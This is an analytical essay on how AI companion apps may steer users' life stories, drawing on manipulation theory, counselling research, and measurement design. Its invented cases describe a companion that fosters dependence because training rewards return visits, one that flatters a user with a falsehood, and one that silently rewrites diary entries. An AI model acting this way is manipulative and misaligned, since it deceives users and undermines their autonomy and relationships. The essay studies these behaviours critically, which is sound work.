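| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution lies in inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

If a companion applied these habits to Mara's year, it would probably leave out the thirty applications, present her decision to teach as the turning point, and end with what she had learned. It would also leave out the possibility that she had treated her deputy badly. The resulting story would be high in agency, and coders might well score it as redemption.

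These habits seem to extend beyond wording. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite some of its own stories to remove clichés and overblown prose, a program could still identify them as AI-written from their narrative features almost as reliably as before. The models' stories also resembled one another more than the human stories did. Russell and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Nina Beguš, in which human stories had more emotional ambiguity and more plot twists than GPT's.

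Tidy endings aren't always happy, however. Acceptance can mean living with a loss, and Gemini's stories had the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings. The human stories also came from published anthologies, whose editors may favour surprise and ambiguity. The comparison therefore can't rule out that ordinary people's diaries contain clear lessons as often as the models' stories do.

Russell and colleagues studied only fiction, so they haven't shown that models favour the same plots when responding to users' life stories. The closest studies of personal accounts don't show it either. One of Yang's participants complained that GPT-4o had given her story a happy ending, but the researchers had instructed it to produce a more balanced version. In Heffner's study, people's messages about unpleasant topics became more positive as they talked to GPT-4, but the researchers didn't code the plots.

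Anthropic found a similar drift in ordinary use. In coaching, counselling and other supportive conversations, people's last three messages were slightly more positive on average than their first three. Claude may lead users towards hopeful endings, or people may open with the problem and finish by saying thank you. Anthropic acknowledges that the usual shape of a conversation may explain some of the change. To show that models favour certain plots, researchers would need to give them many real accounts, including unresolved ones, and compare their replies with those of human listeners.

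### When the system remembers

A chatbot without memory loses its interpretation of a user when the conversation ends, though the user may remember it. A memory feature saves notes about the user or searches old chats, then adds this information to the model's input along with the user's latest message. The model itself need not change.

The notes are summaries, and a slanted one can affect many later conversations. Suppose Mara writes in October that she quite enjoys teaching her evening class, though she misses newspapers and the money is bad. The system saves "User has found fulfilment in teaching after losing her job." When she asks in December how to spend a free weekend, it suggests planning lessons for her new career. She says she likes the idea, which gives the system a reason to save another note about teaching. Within a few months, its notes may consistently describe teaching as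 her vocation, all based on one generous summary. Mara might have corrected "fulfilment" if she had seen it in October, but a note can affect later replies without appearing in them.

Osler uses the term "narrative railroading" for the way algorithms can push self-narratives along a fixed path. In her example, a TikTok user with a passing interest in pottery may be shown so much of it that they come to see pottery as part of who they are. A chatbot's memory could have the same effect through conversation, and an added problem is that the chatbot's suggestions seem to come from someone who knows the user well.

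Sharma and colleagues describe users who kept their own "memory files" with anniversary dates and shared histories, so that a chatbot would remain the same romantic partner from one session to the next. These files preserved a story about the relationship, and therefore about the user, that the system would otherwise have lost.

Yearly summaries show users part of what a service has stored about them. Osler mentions Spotify, which gives listeners statistics about their year and sorts them into types such as "The Connoisseur" and "The Time Traveller". A chatbot with access to a year of conversations can write something much closer to a life story, with a theme, a low point and a lesson. If it tells Mara that this was the year she became a teacher, she may repeat the line to her sister. If the chatbot also saves the summary, next year's conversations will start from it.

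Such a review can draw only on what the user told the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more depressive symptoms held 14.2 per cent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 per cent for others. Someone who writes mostly on bad nights will leave a record that is mostly about those nights. Mara's dinners with her son might never appear in her record, because she wasn't on her phone during them.

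A chatbot's memory can also correct a one-sided story. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a message may look ordinary on its own even when it belongs to a pattern that has recurred for months, and they suggest offering users optional summaries of recurring themes. A person who blames themselves after every argument might be relieved to see this habit described alongside evidence from old chats that they were often not at fault. The same summary could also persuade them that they are self-blaming by nature. The effect may depend on whether the system presents the theme as something the person keeps writing or as a fact about their character.

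## When guided reflection is facilitation and when it is manipulation

A memory note that turns an evening class into a vocation can steer a user for months, even though nobody has lied to her. Whether this is manipulation depends on what the word means, and there is an argument on which nearly every companion would be guilty of it:

1. Every reflective question picks out one part of a life and passes over the rest.
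2. What the question picks out shapes the story the person then tells.
3. People seldom notice this shaping.
4. Shaping someone's thinking without their noticing is manipulation.

If all four premises are true, all guided reflection is manipulation. None of it could be facilitation, which means helping a person work out their own account without steering it by means they would reject. Even asking a friend how a funeral went would count as manipulation, so at least one premise is probably wrong.

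### Carl Rogers and the neutral question

The American psychologist Carl Rogers is a good test of the first premise, because he rejected any attempt to steer a client's self-exploration. A Macmillan textbook reprints part of one of his sessions, in which a weeping client says, "I don't care though." Rogers answers that some part of the client must care, because some part is weeping. He may well have been right, but he gave the tears more weight than the words. According to the textbook, Rogers conceded that nobody can be totally nondirective.

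His student Charles Truax published evidence of this in 1966. Miller (2012) recounts in *MI and Psychotherapy* that five psychotherapists who didn't know the hypothesis rated exchanges from 20 of Rogers's sessions. Rogers's empathy and acceptance tended to follow some kinds of client statement and were unrelated to others. The kinds he responded to most warmly also became more common during the session. He seemed to be rewarding clients for favouring change or speaking well of themselves.

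Twenty sessions with one therapist can't show that his warmth caused the increase. Clients who were feeling better may have said more hopeful things anyway, and Rogers may have been warmer because he enjoyed hearing them. But he was responding selectively, apparently without knowing it, and the agent in Soh's trial had a similar habit of praising commitment, so the first premise seems to be true.

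The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are in two minds about a change. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyses 66 sessions in which therapists and patients with schizophrenia talked about taking medication. Researchers coded what patients said immediately after different kinds of remark:

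| Therapist's remark | Patient argues against medication | Patient argues for it | Neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about not taking it | 58% | 8% | 35% |
| Question about both sides | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Other remarks | 6% | 7% | 87% |

Even the two-sided questions drew arguments for medication almost twice as often as arguments against it. Nine out of ten affirming remarks led to a neutral reply, so general encouragement had less effect than Truax's findings might suggest. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* reports a similar pattern in sessions about substance use. The topic a counsellor asks about may therefore matter more than the warmth of their response, at least for the client's next sentence.

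Therapists choose questions to suit what a patient has just said, so part of the pattern may come from the patients. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, describe a stronger test, in which the same counsellors gave problem drinkers feedback in one of two randomly assigned styles. When counsellors listened and drew out the drinkers' own concerns, the drinkers argued for change about twice as often and resisted half as much as when counsellors tried to persuade them.

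But how often the drinkers argued for change did not predict how much they drank later. In another trial, the linguist Paul Amrhein found that people whose commitment grew stronger during the session were more likely to abstain. The second premise is therefore well supported for what people say in the next minute, but much less so for what they believe a year later.

### Steering in the open

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing deliberately steer their clients, which Rogers did without meaning to. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) explain that the counsellor listens for and draws out the client's own arguments for change, taking care not to strengthen the arguments for staying the same. They deny that this is trickery, because the counsellor can't create a motive the client doesn't have. They also think using the method to sell a product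 or fill private treatment beds is unethical.

Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, are more concerned that motivational interviewing can be manipulative. If a counsellor draws out only the reasons on one side of a decision, the client may never properly weigh good reasons on the other. They also doubt that the method works only when a change fits the client's values, since encouraging even a passing remark in favour of the change might influence behaviour. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because a cancer doctor may sincerely believe that another round of chemotherapy is best for a patient and be wrong. Black and Forsberg still accept the risk of manipulation in some cases, such as helping people keep taking HIV medication, because the benefits are large.

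A client can also know the counsellor's aim without knowing the method. A heavy drinker may realise that the counsellor wants her to drink less, but not that he is choosing which half of her sentence to repeat.

Miller thinks a counsellor should not steer every decision, and should explore both sides equally when clients are considering whether to have children, leave a marriage or change jobs. Deciding what a past event means seems more like these decisions than like deciding whether to cut down on heavy drinking. There are good medical reasons to want someone to drink less, but nobody knows whether Mara, the laid-off page designer, would be better off with a redemption story than with an unresolved one. A companion might reasonably encourage her to see a doctor about her sleep, but it would have much less reason to encourage her to be grateful that she lost her job.

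### What makes influence manipulative?

The argument's last premise resembles a well-known philosophical account. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, usually happen in the open.

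This account doesn't support the argument, because an influence can go unnoticed without being hidden. If Mara rereads the question "What has losing the desk made room for?", she can see that it presupposes she gained something. As Susser and colleagues point out, people are under countless influences but don't feel constantly manipulated, because they can usually reflect on those influences and take them into account. An ordinary question also needn't exploit any weakness. On this account, the fourth premise is false, even if the third is often true.

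Defining manipulation as hidden influence makes open guilt trips hard to explain. Suppose Mara's app sends her the message "I'll be so lonely if you don't write tomorrow." Nothing about it is hidden, yet many people would call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to conceal the strategy and failed. That explanation seems right for a jealous partner, but less so for an app that sends every user the same message.

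The philosopher Robert Noggle's account handles guilt trips better. He thinks a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Mara owes her app nothing, so if it tried to make her feel guilty, that would be manipulative even if she saw exactly what it was doing. But it is hard to say which attitudes to one's own past are faulty. Mara would be wrong to believe that the publisher had dismissed only her. Her redemption and contamination stories, however, contain the same facts, and there is no agreed standard for how hopeful a person should be about losing a job. Noggle's account therefore works less well when somebody pushes a true story than when the story is false.

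Both accounts concern human manipulators. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how a system could manipulate people without its designers intending it, and identifies four criteria that a definition might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. Suppose a companion chooses a reply tonight (a₁), the reply affects Mara's state tomorrow (s₂), and training rewards the system if she comes back (r₂):

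a₁ → s₂ → r₂

If people return more often when they feel unable to cope alone, a system that maximises its total reward over many days has an incentive to make Mara feel that way. A system trained only on tonight's rating wouldn't have this incentive, though it might still flatter her. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems, which need more than one step to get a user addicted.

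A system can have an incentive without having learned to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which they attribute to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They stress that designers remain responsible. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

Harm is especially hard to judge in a life story. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition in which an action is harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. Applying this to Mara would require knowing how her story would have developed without the companion. Her original story is a poor substitute, because she might have changed it anyway, perhaps for the better.

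Influence can also meet some of these criteria and not others. Rogers's selective warmth was covert but apparently unintended, while a motivational interviewer intends to influence the client and may say so. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated without losing autonomy, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology causes such a loss.

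### Who has authority over the story

Most theories of manipulation concern decisions, such as what to buy or how to vote. But a person's self-narrative can go wrong even when they make no decision and no one is trying to manipulate them.

Osler takes the term "narrative deference" from the philosopher Eleanor Byrne. It means giving someone else's account authority over one's own, and Byrne applies it to experiences central to a person's life story. It can happen when illness or trauma has left someone unable to remember an important event. Osler accepts that a chatbot can't supply such memories, because it wasn't there. She is more concerned about its interpretations. A chatbot can feel like another person while seeming as impartial as a machine, so users may give its reading of their lives more authority than it deserves.

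Osler adds that models learn social prejudices from their training data. A user from a marginalised group might therefore defer to a story that fits other people's expectations, believing it to be objective.

Deference can be reasonable. A patient who was delirious for a week has good reason to believe the account of a nurse who saw what happened. But a companion usually knows less about an event than the person describing it.

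Regina Fabry's term "narrative gaslighting" describes a more direct attack on someone's authority. As Osler summarises it, one person undermines another's confidence in their ability to describe their own life reliably, for example by questioning their memories or interpretations. This can make the person who is doubting themselves easier to manipulate. Osler thinks devices can have a similar effect. A person might begin to doubt their memories of an abusive relationship if their phone keeps showing them photographs that suggest love and care.

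A companion can correct a user without gaslighting them. If Mara writes that her publisher never apologised, the companion could point out that her April entry mentions an apology. She can reread the entry and decide whether the apology was real. If the companion instead tells her that she tends to remember things as worse than they were, she can't check this, and she may come to doubt her other memories.

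Osler has the opposite worry, that a sycophantic chatbot gives the narrator too much control. Her sister would confirm that Osler was a bossy older sibling but would doubt her if she claimed to have been a quiet one. A chatbot has no shared memories with the user, so it could regularly confirm a cruel person's claim to be self-sacrificing.

Leaving the user in charge is not enough, because a companion that never disagrees can help people deceive themselves, even though it is unlikely to gaslight them. One that disagrees readily is less likely to support self-deception but could gaslight users, particularly if it has misunderstood what happened.

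### Five cases

The first case involves another invented user, Tom, whose father died in March. One evening he writes about clearing out his father's house, and his companion asks, "What has losing him taught you?" The question assumes there was a lesson, and Tom may not be ready for one. But the assumption is easy to see, and he can answer that it has taught him nothing. Asked once, this is clumsy facilitation. If the companion asked it every week and responded warmly only when he found a lesson, it would be steering him much as Truax thought Rogers steered clients, and Tom would find that harder to notice. "Has it changed anything for you?" would be a better question.

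In the second case, Mara writes that her evening class is fine, and the app, without being asked, rewrites this as "Losing the desk led me to work I love." If the app showed her both versions and let her discard the second, the rewrite would be presumptuous but easy to reject. If it saved only the rewrite, she might later mistake it for her own judgement. The influence would then be hidden in Susser's sense, because the original entry that could have revealed it would be gone. It would also exploit her trust in her own diary. A company that knowingly designed the app to do this would be manipulating her, even if the designers only wanted to cheer people up.

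In the third case, Mara instead asks the companion for three versions of her year. It writes one that ends with teaching, one about losing the job she had wanted, and one that leaves the outcome open. It keeps her original and marks what it has added. This is facilitation because she asked for the rewriting and can see what the companion did. She might still defer to the companion by choosing the best-written version over the most accurate one, and people in Yang's study felt less ownership of a text after an AI system had rewritten it.

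The fourth case is a flattering falsehood. Mara writes that she always treated her deputy fairly, but in February she had written that she presented his redesign to the publisher as her own. The companion has access to both entries and tells her that she was clearly a fair boss. On Noggle's account this looks like manipulation, at least if the system was trying to please her, because it supports a belief that the evidence contradicts. But Mara is mostly directing the story herself, so the failure is closer to Osler's excess of control. That the story was her own doesn't make the companion's response facilitation. If the companion had never seen the February entry, its mistake would have been more innocent, though it still shouldn't have vouched for events it knew only from her.

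In the last case, the companion tells Mara that nobody else has really listened to her and that she only gets through bad evenings because of their talks. She has a sister who rings every Sunday. The system has learned to write this way because users who feel dependent come back more often. This is wrong under all three accounts. Mara doesn't know the purpose of the messages, her belief about her sister is false, and the reward in training depends on changing her. She may also be harmed if she stops answering her sister's calls. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits the case well because Mara can read every message without knowing what it is for.

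### Six tests and their objections

The cases suggest six tests for a companion. The first is whether the developer could tell users what a feature is for without making them feel deceived. The company in the last case could hardly tell Mara that it wanted her to feel unable to cope alone. But disclosure may not inform users if it appears only in terms of service that nobody reads. Developers may also not know every aim that a system has picked up in training, so they could sincerely believe that they pass this test and be wrong.

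It also matters whether users can tell where an interpretation came from. If the hopeful rewrite were kept separate and clearly marked, it would be a suggestion, but in Mara's diary it looks like her own conclusion. One objection is that a good idea is no worse for coming from someone else. The woman in Yang's study who got the word "beneficial" from the AI was glad to have it. The test should therefore allow insights from the AI as long as users can see their source. Even this test can be hard to apply, because a leading question may prompt Mara to express the companion's idea in her own words.

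A third test is whether the user is free to decline. Tom should be able to skip the question about his father, or reject what it assumes, without the companion asking again or making him feel guilty. Miller and Rollnick describe a drug treatment trial whose manual required counsellors to end a single session by drawing up a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of clients coped well and used almost no drugs over the next year. The others' expressed commitment fell to zero just as the planning began, and they kept using drugs often, though about half as often as before. This resembles the link between demands for a decision and career doubt in Soh's trial, though the less ready clients may have struggled anyway. But a companion that drops every subject at the first sign of reluctance could help someone avoid a problem for years.

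Companions can also be judged on whether they leave room for alternative stories, including an unresolved one. One objection is that balance can do harm. Miller reports on 659 problem drinkers who were drinking much less a year after treatment. Those who said they had cut down after weighing the pros and cons had more than twice the risk of relapse over the following years. They may have been less sure about stopping in the first place, but the finding is a reason not to assume that seeing both sides always helps. Some alternatives also don't deserve equal treatment. A companion shouldn't offer a victim of abuse a version in which they brought it on themselves.

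The fifth test is consistency with the facts. The companion should not endorse a claim that contradicts what it knows, and it should point out when it has heard only one side. This would rule out calling Mara a fair boss. But her old diary entries may be wrong too. If the companion treats everything she wrote on a bad night as evidence against her, it may move from correcting her towards gaslighting her. The test also provides no way to choose between stories that contain the same facts.

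Finally, one can ask whether the user would still accept the influence later, knowing how it came about. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel played. Mara might feel that way if she learned that the app had overwritten her diary, but probably not if she learned that it had written the three versions she asked for. But an influence can change the person who later judges it. Most of the Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and a heavily dependent Mara might sincerely defend her companion. Her endorsement is better evidence if she gives it after spending time away from the system and hearing what other people think.

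Applied to the five cases, assuming that the app saves only its own version in the second, the tests give these results:

| Test | Lesson from a loss | Unrequested rewrite | Requested versions | Flattering falsehood | Story of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aim | Mostly | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Visible source | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free to decline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In form only |
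| Alternatives | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Contact with facts | Depends on the answer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Later endorsement | Possible | Doubtful | Likely | Doubtful | Unlikely |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake because they don't matter equally. The story of dependence passes the test of visible source, since Mara knows the companion wrote it, but this hardly counts in its favour. A hidden aim that works against the user seems enough to make something manipulation, whatever the other answers are. Failing to offer alternatives is a much smaller fault, which most ordinary questions share.

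### The Reflective Agency Framework

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and Wellesley College have proposed similar standards for design. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, define reflective agency as the capacity to interpret one's experiences and find meaning in them autonomously. Their Reflective Agency Framework, which draws on phenomenology and Aristotle's ethics, has five principles:

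- Internal origination: the user starts the reflection, and its meaning comes from within.
- Calibrated responsiveness: the system gives more or less help depending on the user's state.
- Reflective ambiguity: the system leaves room for several interpretations.
- Transparency of mediation: users can understand how the system reached its interpretation.
- Self-continuity and ethical flourishing: the system supports a coherent self-narrative and growth in line with the user's values, while encouraging critical reflection.

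Reflective ambiguity is close to the test of alternatives, and internal origination overlaps heavily with visible source and freedom to decline. But internal origination is stricter. Taken literally, it would count the word "beneficial" as a failure because the AI suggested it. Transparency of mediation differs from having an open aim. An app could explain exactly how it calculated Mara's mood from her entries without disclosing that it shows her the result to keep her subscribed.

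None of the principles directly requires a companion to check a story against facts, although critical reflection might lead to that. Coherence could even make a story less accurate if a system smoothed over the February entry to keep Mara's account consistent. Calibrated responsiveness adds something the six tests lack, since Tom may need different questions in the week of the funeral than a year later. But a system has to learn a good deal about someone's emotional state to adapt to it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this raises concerns about surveillance and that a very responsive system may reinforce distorted thinking.

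They used the framework to review six apps (Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper) by reading their documentation and marketing and trying them. Day One left most of the reflecting to the user. Mindsera automatically produced summaries of the user's mental state, such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". Mindsera and Rosebud presented overviews right after an entry, before users had time to reconsider what they had written. When a user mentioned ongoing stress, Wysa directed them to a gratitude list by default.

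The gratitude list is a useful test of the framework. It is open about what it asks for, and the positive writing experiments suggest it may improve someone's mood. But it can also leave out whatever is causing the stress. If Mara is stressed because she can't pay the rent, listing good things may help her feel better that evening while keeping the most important fact out of her account.

Transparency was the weakest area. None of the apps explicitly stated during ordinary use that the user was interacting with AI, although Wysa did so when asked and Rosebud briefly mentioned "AI analysis". Mindsera introduced its AI features step by step but did not show how it reached its interpretations. The review describes the apps as they were in 2025, and the researchers used their own judgement to decide which features counted as leaving the user in charge.

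Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to start reflections always or mostly by themselves. Thirteen disagreed that a journal entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts, yet seven chose "Help rewriting my story" as something they would want from AI when discussing a challenge. Fifteen found it very helpful when AI expanded their reflections with prompts or interpretations, while ten found summaries and tags very helpful.

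These answers fit the distinction between requested and unrequested rewriting, but 20 people can't show what users in general want. Preferences are also an uncertain guide to what is manipulative. Four of the 20 would rather not be reminded that they are talking to an AI, but under the framework their app would remind them anyway. That seems defensible if the reminders are occasional, though it would be a mistake to interrupt Tom's account of the funeral with one.

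### What developers and European law require

Developers' own rules partly overlap with these tests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to treat influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which resembles the test of open aim. It also distinguishes reliance that users would endorse on reflection from reliance they would not, which resembles the test of later endorsement. OpenAI, in 2025 versions of its Model Spec, told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and listed selective emphasis as one way of doing so.

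Truax's analysis shows why the rule about selective emphasis is hard to follow in reflective conversation. A model has to emphasise something in every reply to Mara about her year, though it can avoid choosing that emphasis to serve a hidden purpose. A written rule is also weak evidence of how a model will behave, as the frequent praise from Soh's agent showed.

European law sets a much higher threshold. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The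 European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish such techniques from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

Legal scholars and researchers debated the wording while the Act was still a draft. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed interpreting "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness, and defined intent in terms of a system's planning, much as Carroll and colleagues do. This reading would distinguish systematic manipulation from a reply that happened to mislead someone. The paper treated covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warned that relying on it can backfire.

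The prohibition could apply to the story of dependence if it led Mara to cut off her sister or spend more than she could afford, and if the harm was serious enough. It would probably not apply to the hopeful rewrite, because an app could convince her of a more cheerful account of the worst year of her life, in place of her own, without changing any of her decisions.

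## How to measure an AI's influence on a self-narrative

Suppose Mara's sister suspects that an app has talked Mara into its account of that year. To check, a researcher would have to find out what the app wrote, how much of it entered Mara's own account, how long it stayed there, and whether she would still want it after learning where it came from. In November, the app might call teaching her vocation, and Mara might never repeat the word. She might repeat it to her sister that week and drop it by spring. Or she might still use it a year later and be annoyed to learn that it came from a summary the app wrote.

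| Quantity | Instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI said | Coding of the transcript, turn by turn | Can't show what the user took from it |
| What entered the user's account | A retelling without the AI, coded for a chosen theme | The user may have reached the theme alone |
| What lasted | The same retelling months later | People drop out, and their lives change |
| What the user endorses | The same question before and after disclosure | The influence may have changed the person who judges it |

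### Transcripts and questionnaires

Nepal's audit shows that researchers can code a companion's half of a conversation. Nepal and colleagues compare this to the routine check in health research that patients received the intended treatment. Language models can do some of the coding. For *InterviewPlayground* (2026), three people with experience in qualitative research made 1,800 judgements about interview excerpts, including whether the questions were leading. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed only moderately with their median rating, but the three agreed with each other about as well.

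Tracing what the user took from the conversation is harder. A program can search Mara's later entries for the companion's phrases, but it could miss an idea she adopted and put in her own words, such as the idea that the closure freed her. It could also miss emotional framing she took from the companion. Nepal and colleagues mention a study of the journalling system DiaryMate in which users took on the model's emotional framing in place of their own.

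Questionnaires are quicker than coding, but most don't measure the story itself. The Self-Concept Clarity Scale, which the psychologist Jennifer Campbell and colleagues published in 1996, has 12 statements about how clear, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about themselves are. Mara could score higher after settling on either the redemption or the contamination story, and lower while she was working out which was true.

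Two other scales measure something closer to narrative identity. *Development and Validation of the Awareness of Narrative Identity Questionnaire (ANIQ)* describes a scale that measures how far people see order, causes and common themes in their memories. The Narrative Identity Self-Evaluation, which Kommers used with the house of windows, also has a subscale for disturbances in narrative identity. Soroko, Kleka and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative identity and psychopathology*, call it the only self-report measure with such a subscale. These scales might show that a companion had left someone feeling that their story was broken, but they don't record what that story is.

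Ratings of ownership and authenticity, like those in Yang's study, apply to a particular text. Yang and colleagues trace the feeling of ownership to investing oneself in something, controlling it and being familiar with it. Familiarity grows with rereading, so an AI-written entry might feel more like Mara's own in June than it did in November, even if she hasn't reconsidered it. A high rating could mean that she kept her own version or that she fully absorbed the companion's. To tell which, researchers would need a record of who wrote each sentence.

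### Can a language model code life stories?

A large trial produces thousands of accounts, too many for a few trained people to score, so models would have to do much of the coding. The fair standard for them is how closely trained people agree with each other. In *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples*, the intraclass correlation between coders was 0.70 for agency and 0.76 for communion. *Can a Commercial Video Game Prevent Depression?*, a randomised trial whose participants wrote roughly five lines on each of three key scenes, reports only 0.58 for agency and 0.67 for redemption.

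Several studies have compared models with people on related tasks. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines agency and communion, among other qualities, in children's stories written by AI. *The Patients' Voice in Clostridioides difficile Infection* covers testimonials from people with a serious bowel infection. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, Pan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the stress in veterans' accounts of leaving the military. *Stable Personas* (2026) tests ratings of attention-deficit symptoms in narratives that models wrote while playing a character. The models in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) learned to score the needs for achievement, affiliation and power in stories people wrote about ambiguous pictures. The study's supplement compares their results with those of single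 human raters in earlier research.

| Study | What was rated | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Once Upon a Bias* | Agency, communion, ability, family emphasis | 0.76–0.80 | 0.18–0.36 |
| *The Patients' Voice* | Topics in testimonials | 0.79 on average | 0.60–0.73 |
| Galatzer-Levy and colleagues | Stress | Ten experts, averaged | 0.95 |
| *Stable Personas* | Attention-deficit symptoms | 0.92 | 0.95 |
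| *Automatic implicit motive codings* | Achievement, affiliation, power | 0.75–0.82 on average | 0.88–0.92 |

The studies use different statistics, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The two figures of 0.95 are based on just 20 texts each, and the margin of error in *Stable Personas* runs from 0.57 to 0.99. Still, models seem to do well when they rate how much of something, such as distress, a text contains, or when researchers train them for the task. The only study in the table that compares models with people on agency and communion by name has the worst result, though it concerns children's fiction.

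How well models can code redemption and contamination is even less certain. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also had Gemini look for these arcs, but their ten experts had rated stress, not the arcs. In the testimonials, human coders agreed least on the story's overall arc (68.8 per cent of the time), and the two models diverged substantially on individual arcs. The case for using a model to code redemption therefore rests mostly on its success at other tasks.

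A validation test can also be too easy if it leaves out ambiguous cases. Nepal and colleagues chose models whose agreement with an answer key was no more than 0.05 below the agreement between two people. But the key contained only turns on which both people had agreed. That is partly why, for challenge, the chosen model's agreement with the key was 0.85 when the two people's agreement was 0.34. A test for life stories should include ambiguous ones, like Mara's unresolved version.

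The model should also read the whole account rather than a summary. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compares human and AI summaries of life story interviews with Americans. In one example, the human summary says that a woman became an administrative assistant to prioritise earning money, while the AI summary opens by calling her account "detailed and heartfelt". A coder who saw only the AI summary would start with a favourable impression of her.

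### When a model marks its own style

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds that models' ratings match people's well when they rank story-writing systems, but only weakly or moderately for individual stories. Errors on individual stories matter less in a trial if they are random, because a trial compares averages and random errors tend to cancel out. But errors that are more common in one group would still bias the comparison, and a model might make such errors if it gives higher ratings to prose like its own.

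Suppose that a quarter of people who keep a journal and a quarter of companion users tell a redemption story. A model used to code the accounts correctly labels 80 per cent of these stories as redemptive. It also wrongly applies that label to 5 per cent of the other accounts from journallers and 15 per cent of those from companion users, who have picked up phrases such as "a new chapter". The model would label about 24 per cent of journallers' accounts and 31 per cent of companion users' accounts as redemptive, a difference produced entirely by its errors.

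Adding more models may not help. *Stable Personas* warns that models can agree because they share biases, and two of its three AI raters were the same models that wrote the narratives. The close match with human experts is reassuring, but it comes from those 20 texts. A trial should have people score a random sample from every group without knowing which group it came from, then calculate the model's error rates separately for each group. Researchers could also rewrite some accounts in plainer words without changing the events or links, and check whether the scores stay the same.

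### Thirty-four per cent against twenty-two

Even perfect coding can't show where a theme came from. If Mara says next spring that losing the desk gave her back her evenings, the companion may have suggested it, or she may have noticed it over dinner with her son. Nobody can settle this for one person from her later account alone. Researchers can estimate it for a group if they let chance decide who hears the suggestion. Uptake is then the difference between two shares:

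uptake = share of later accounts with the theme when the AI was randomly assigned to offer it − share when it was not

In an invented trial, 392 people have a companion that suggests their loss made room for something better, and another 392 have one that doesn't. Months later, 34 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second include this theme in their accounts. Uptake is 12 percentage points. The standard error is

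√(0.34 × 0.66 / 392 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 392) ≈ 0.032

and 1.96 times that is about 6 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 18.

With the AI, 34 per cent told the story that way, and 22 per cent would probably have done so without it, so the AI's estimated effect is 12 percentage points. This is a net figure. It could mean that 12 people in every hundred adopted the theme because of the AI, or that 15 did and three who would otherwise have reached it rejected it because a machine had suggested it first.

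A broad theme like this one misses most of what a companion tells a particular user. To measure more personal interpretations, researchers could have a model draft two for each person's story before the conversations begin. For Mara, these might be that the closure freed her evenings and that it showed her she could teach. The companion would offer one at random, and coders would later check her story for both without knowing which she had heard. Across users, the frequency of the interpretations that weren't offered would show how often people arrive at such ideas by themselves.

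### A trial with four groups

No trial has yet combined these measures. One that did could run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit adults who lost a job in the past year. An interviewer asks each of them what happened and what has happened since, notes some checkable facts, and asks what they hope to gain from reflecting. A model then drafts two hopeful readings that fit the person's account but don't already appear in it.
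2. A computer randomly assigns each person to a blank journal, an AI that asks neutral questions, an AI that also offers one of the redemptive readings, or a human listener. Everyone has three 20-minute sessions a week for four weeks.
3. Coders check the transcripts to confirm that the neutral AI stayed neutral and the other one offered its reading.
4. One month and six months after the last session, an interviewer who doesn't know the person's group asks for the story again. The participant has no AI and no old entries to consult. Questionnaires follow a few days later, so that they don't influence the telling.
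5. After the six-month interview and questionnaires, someone else tells participants what their group was for and asks whether they endorse their present account.

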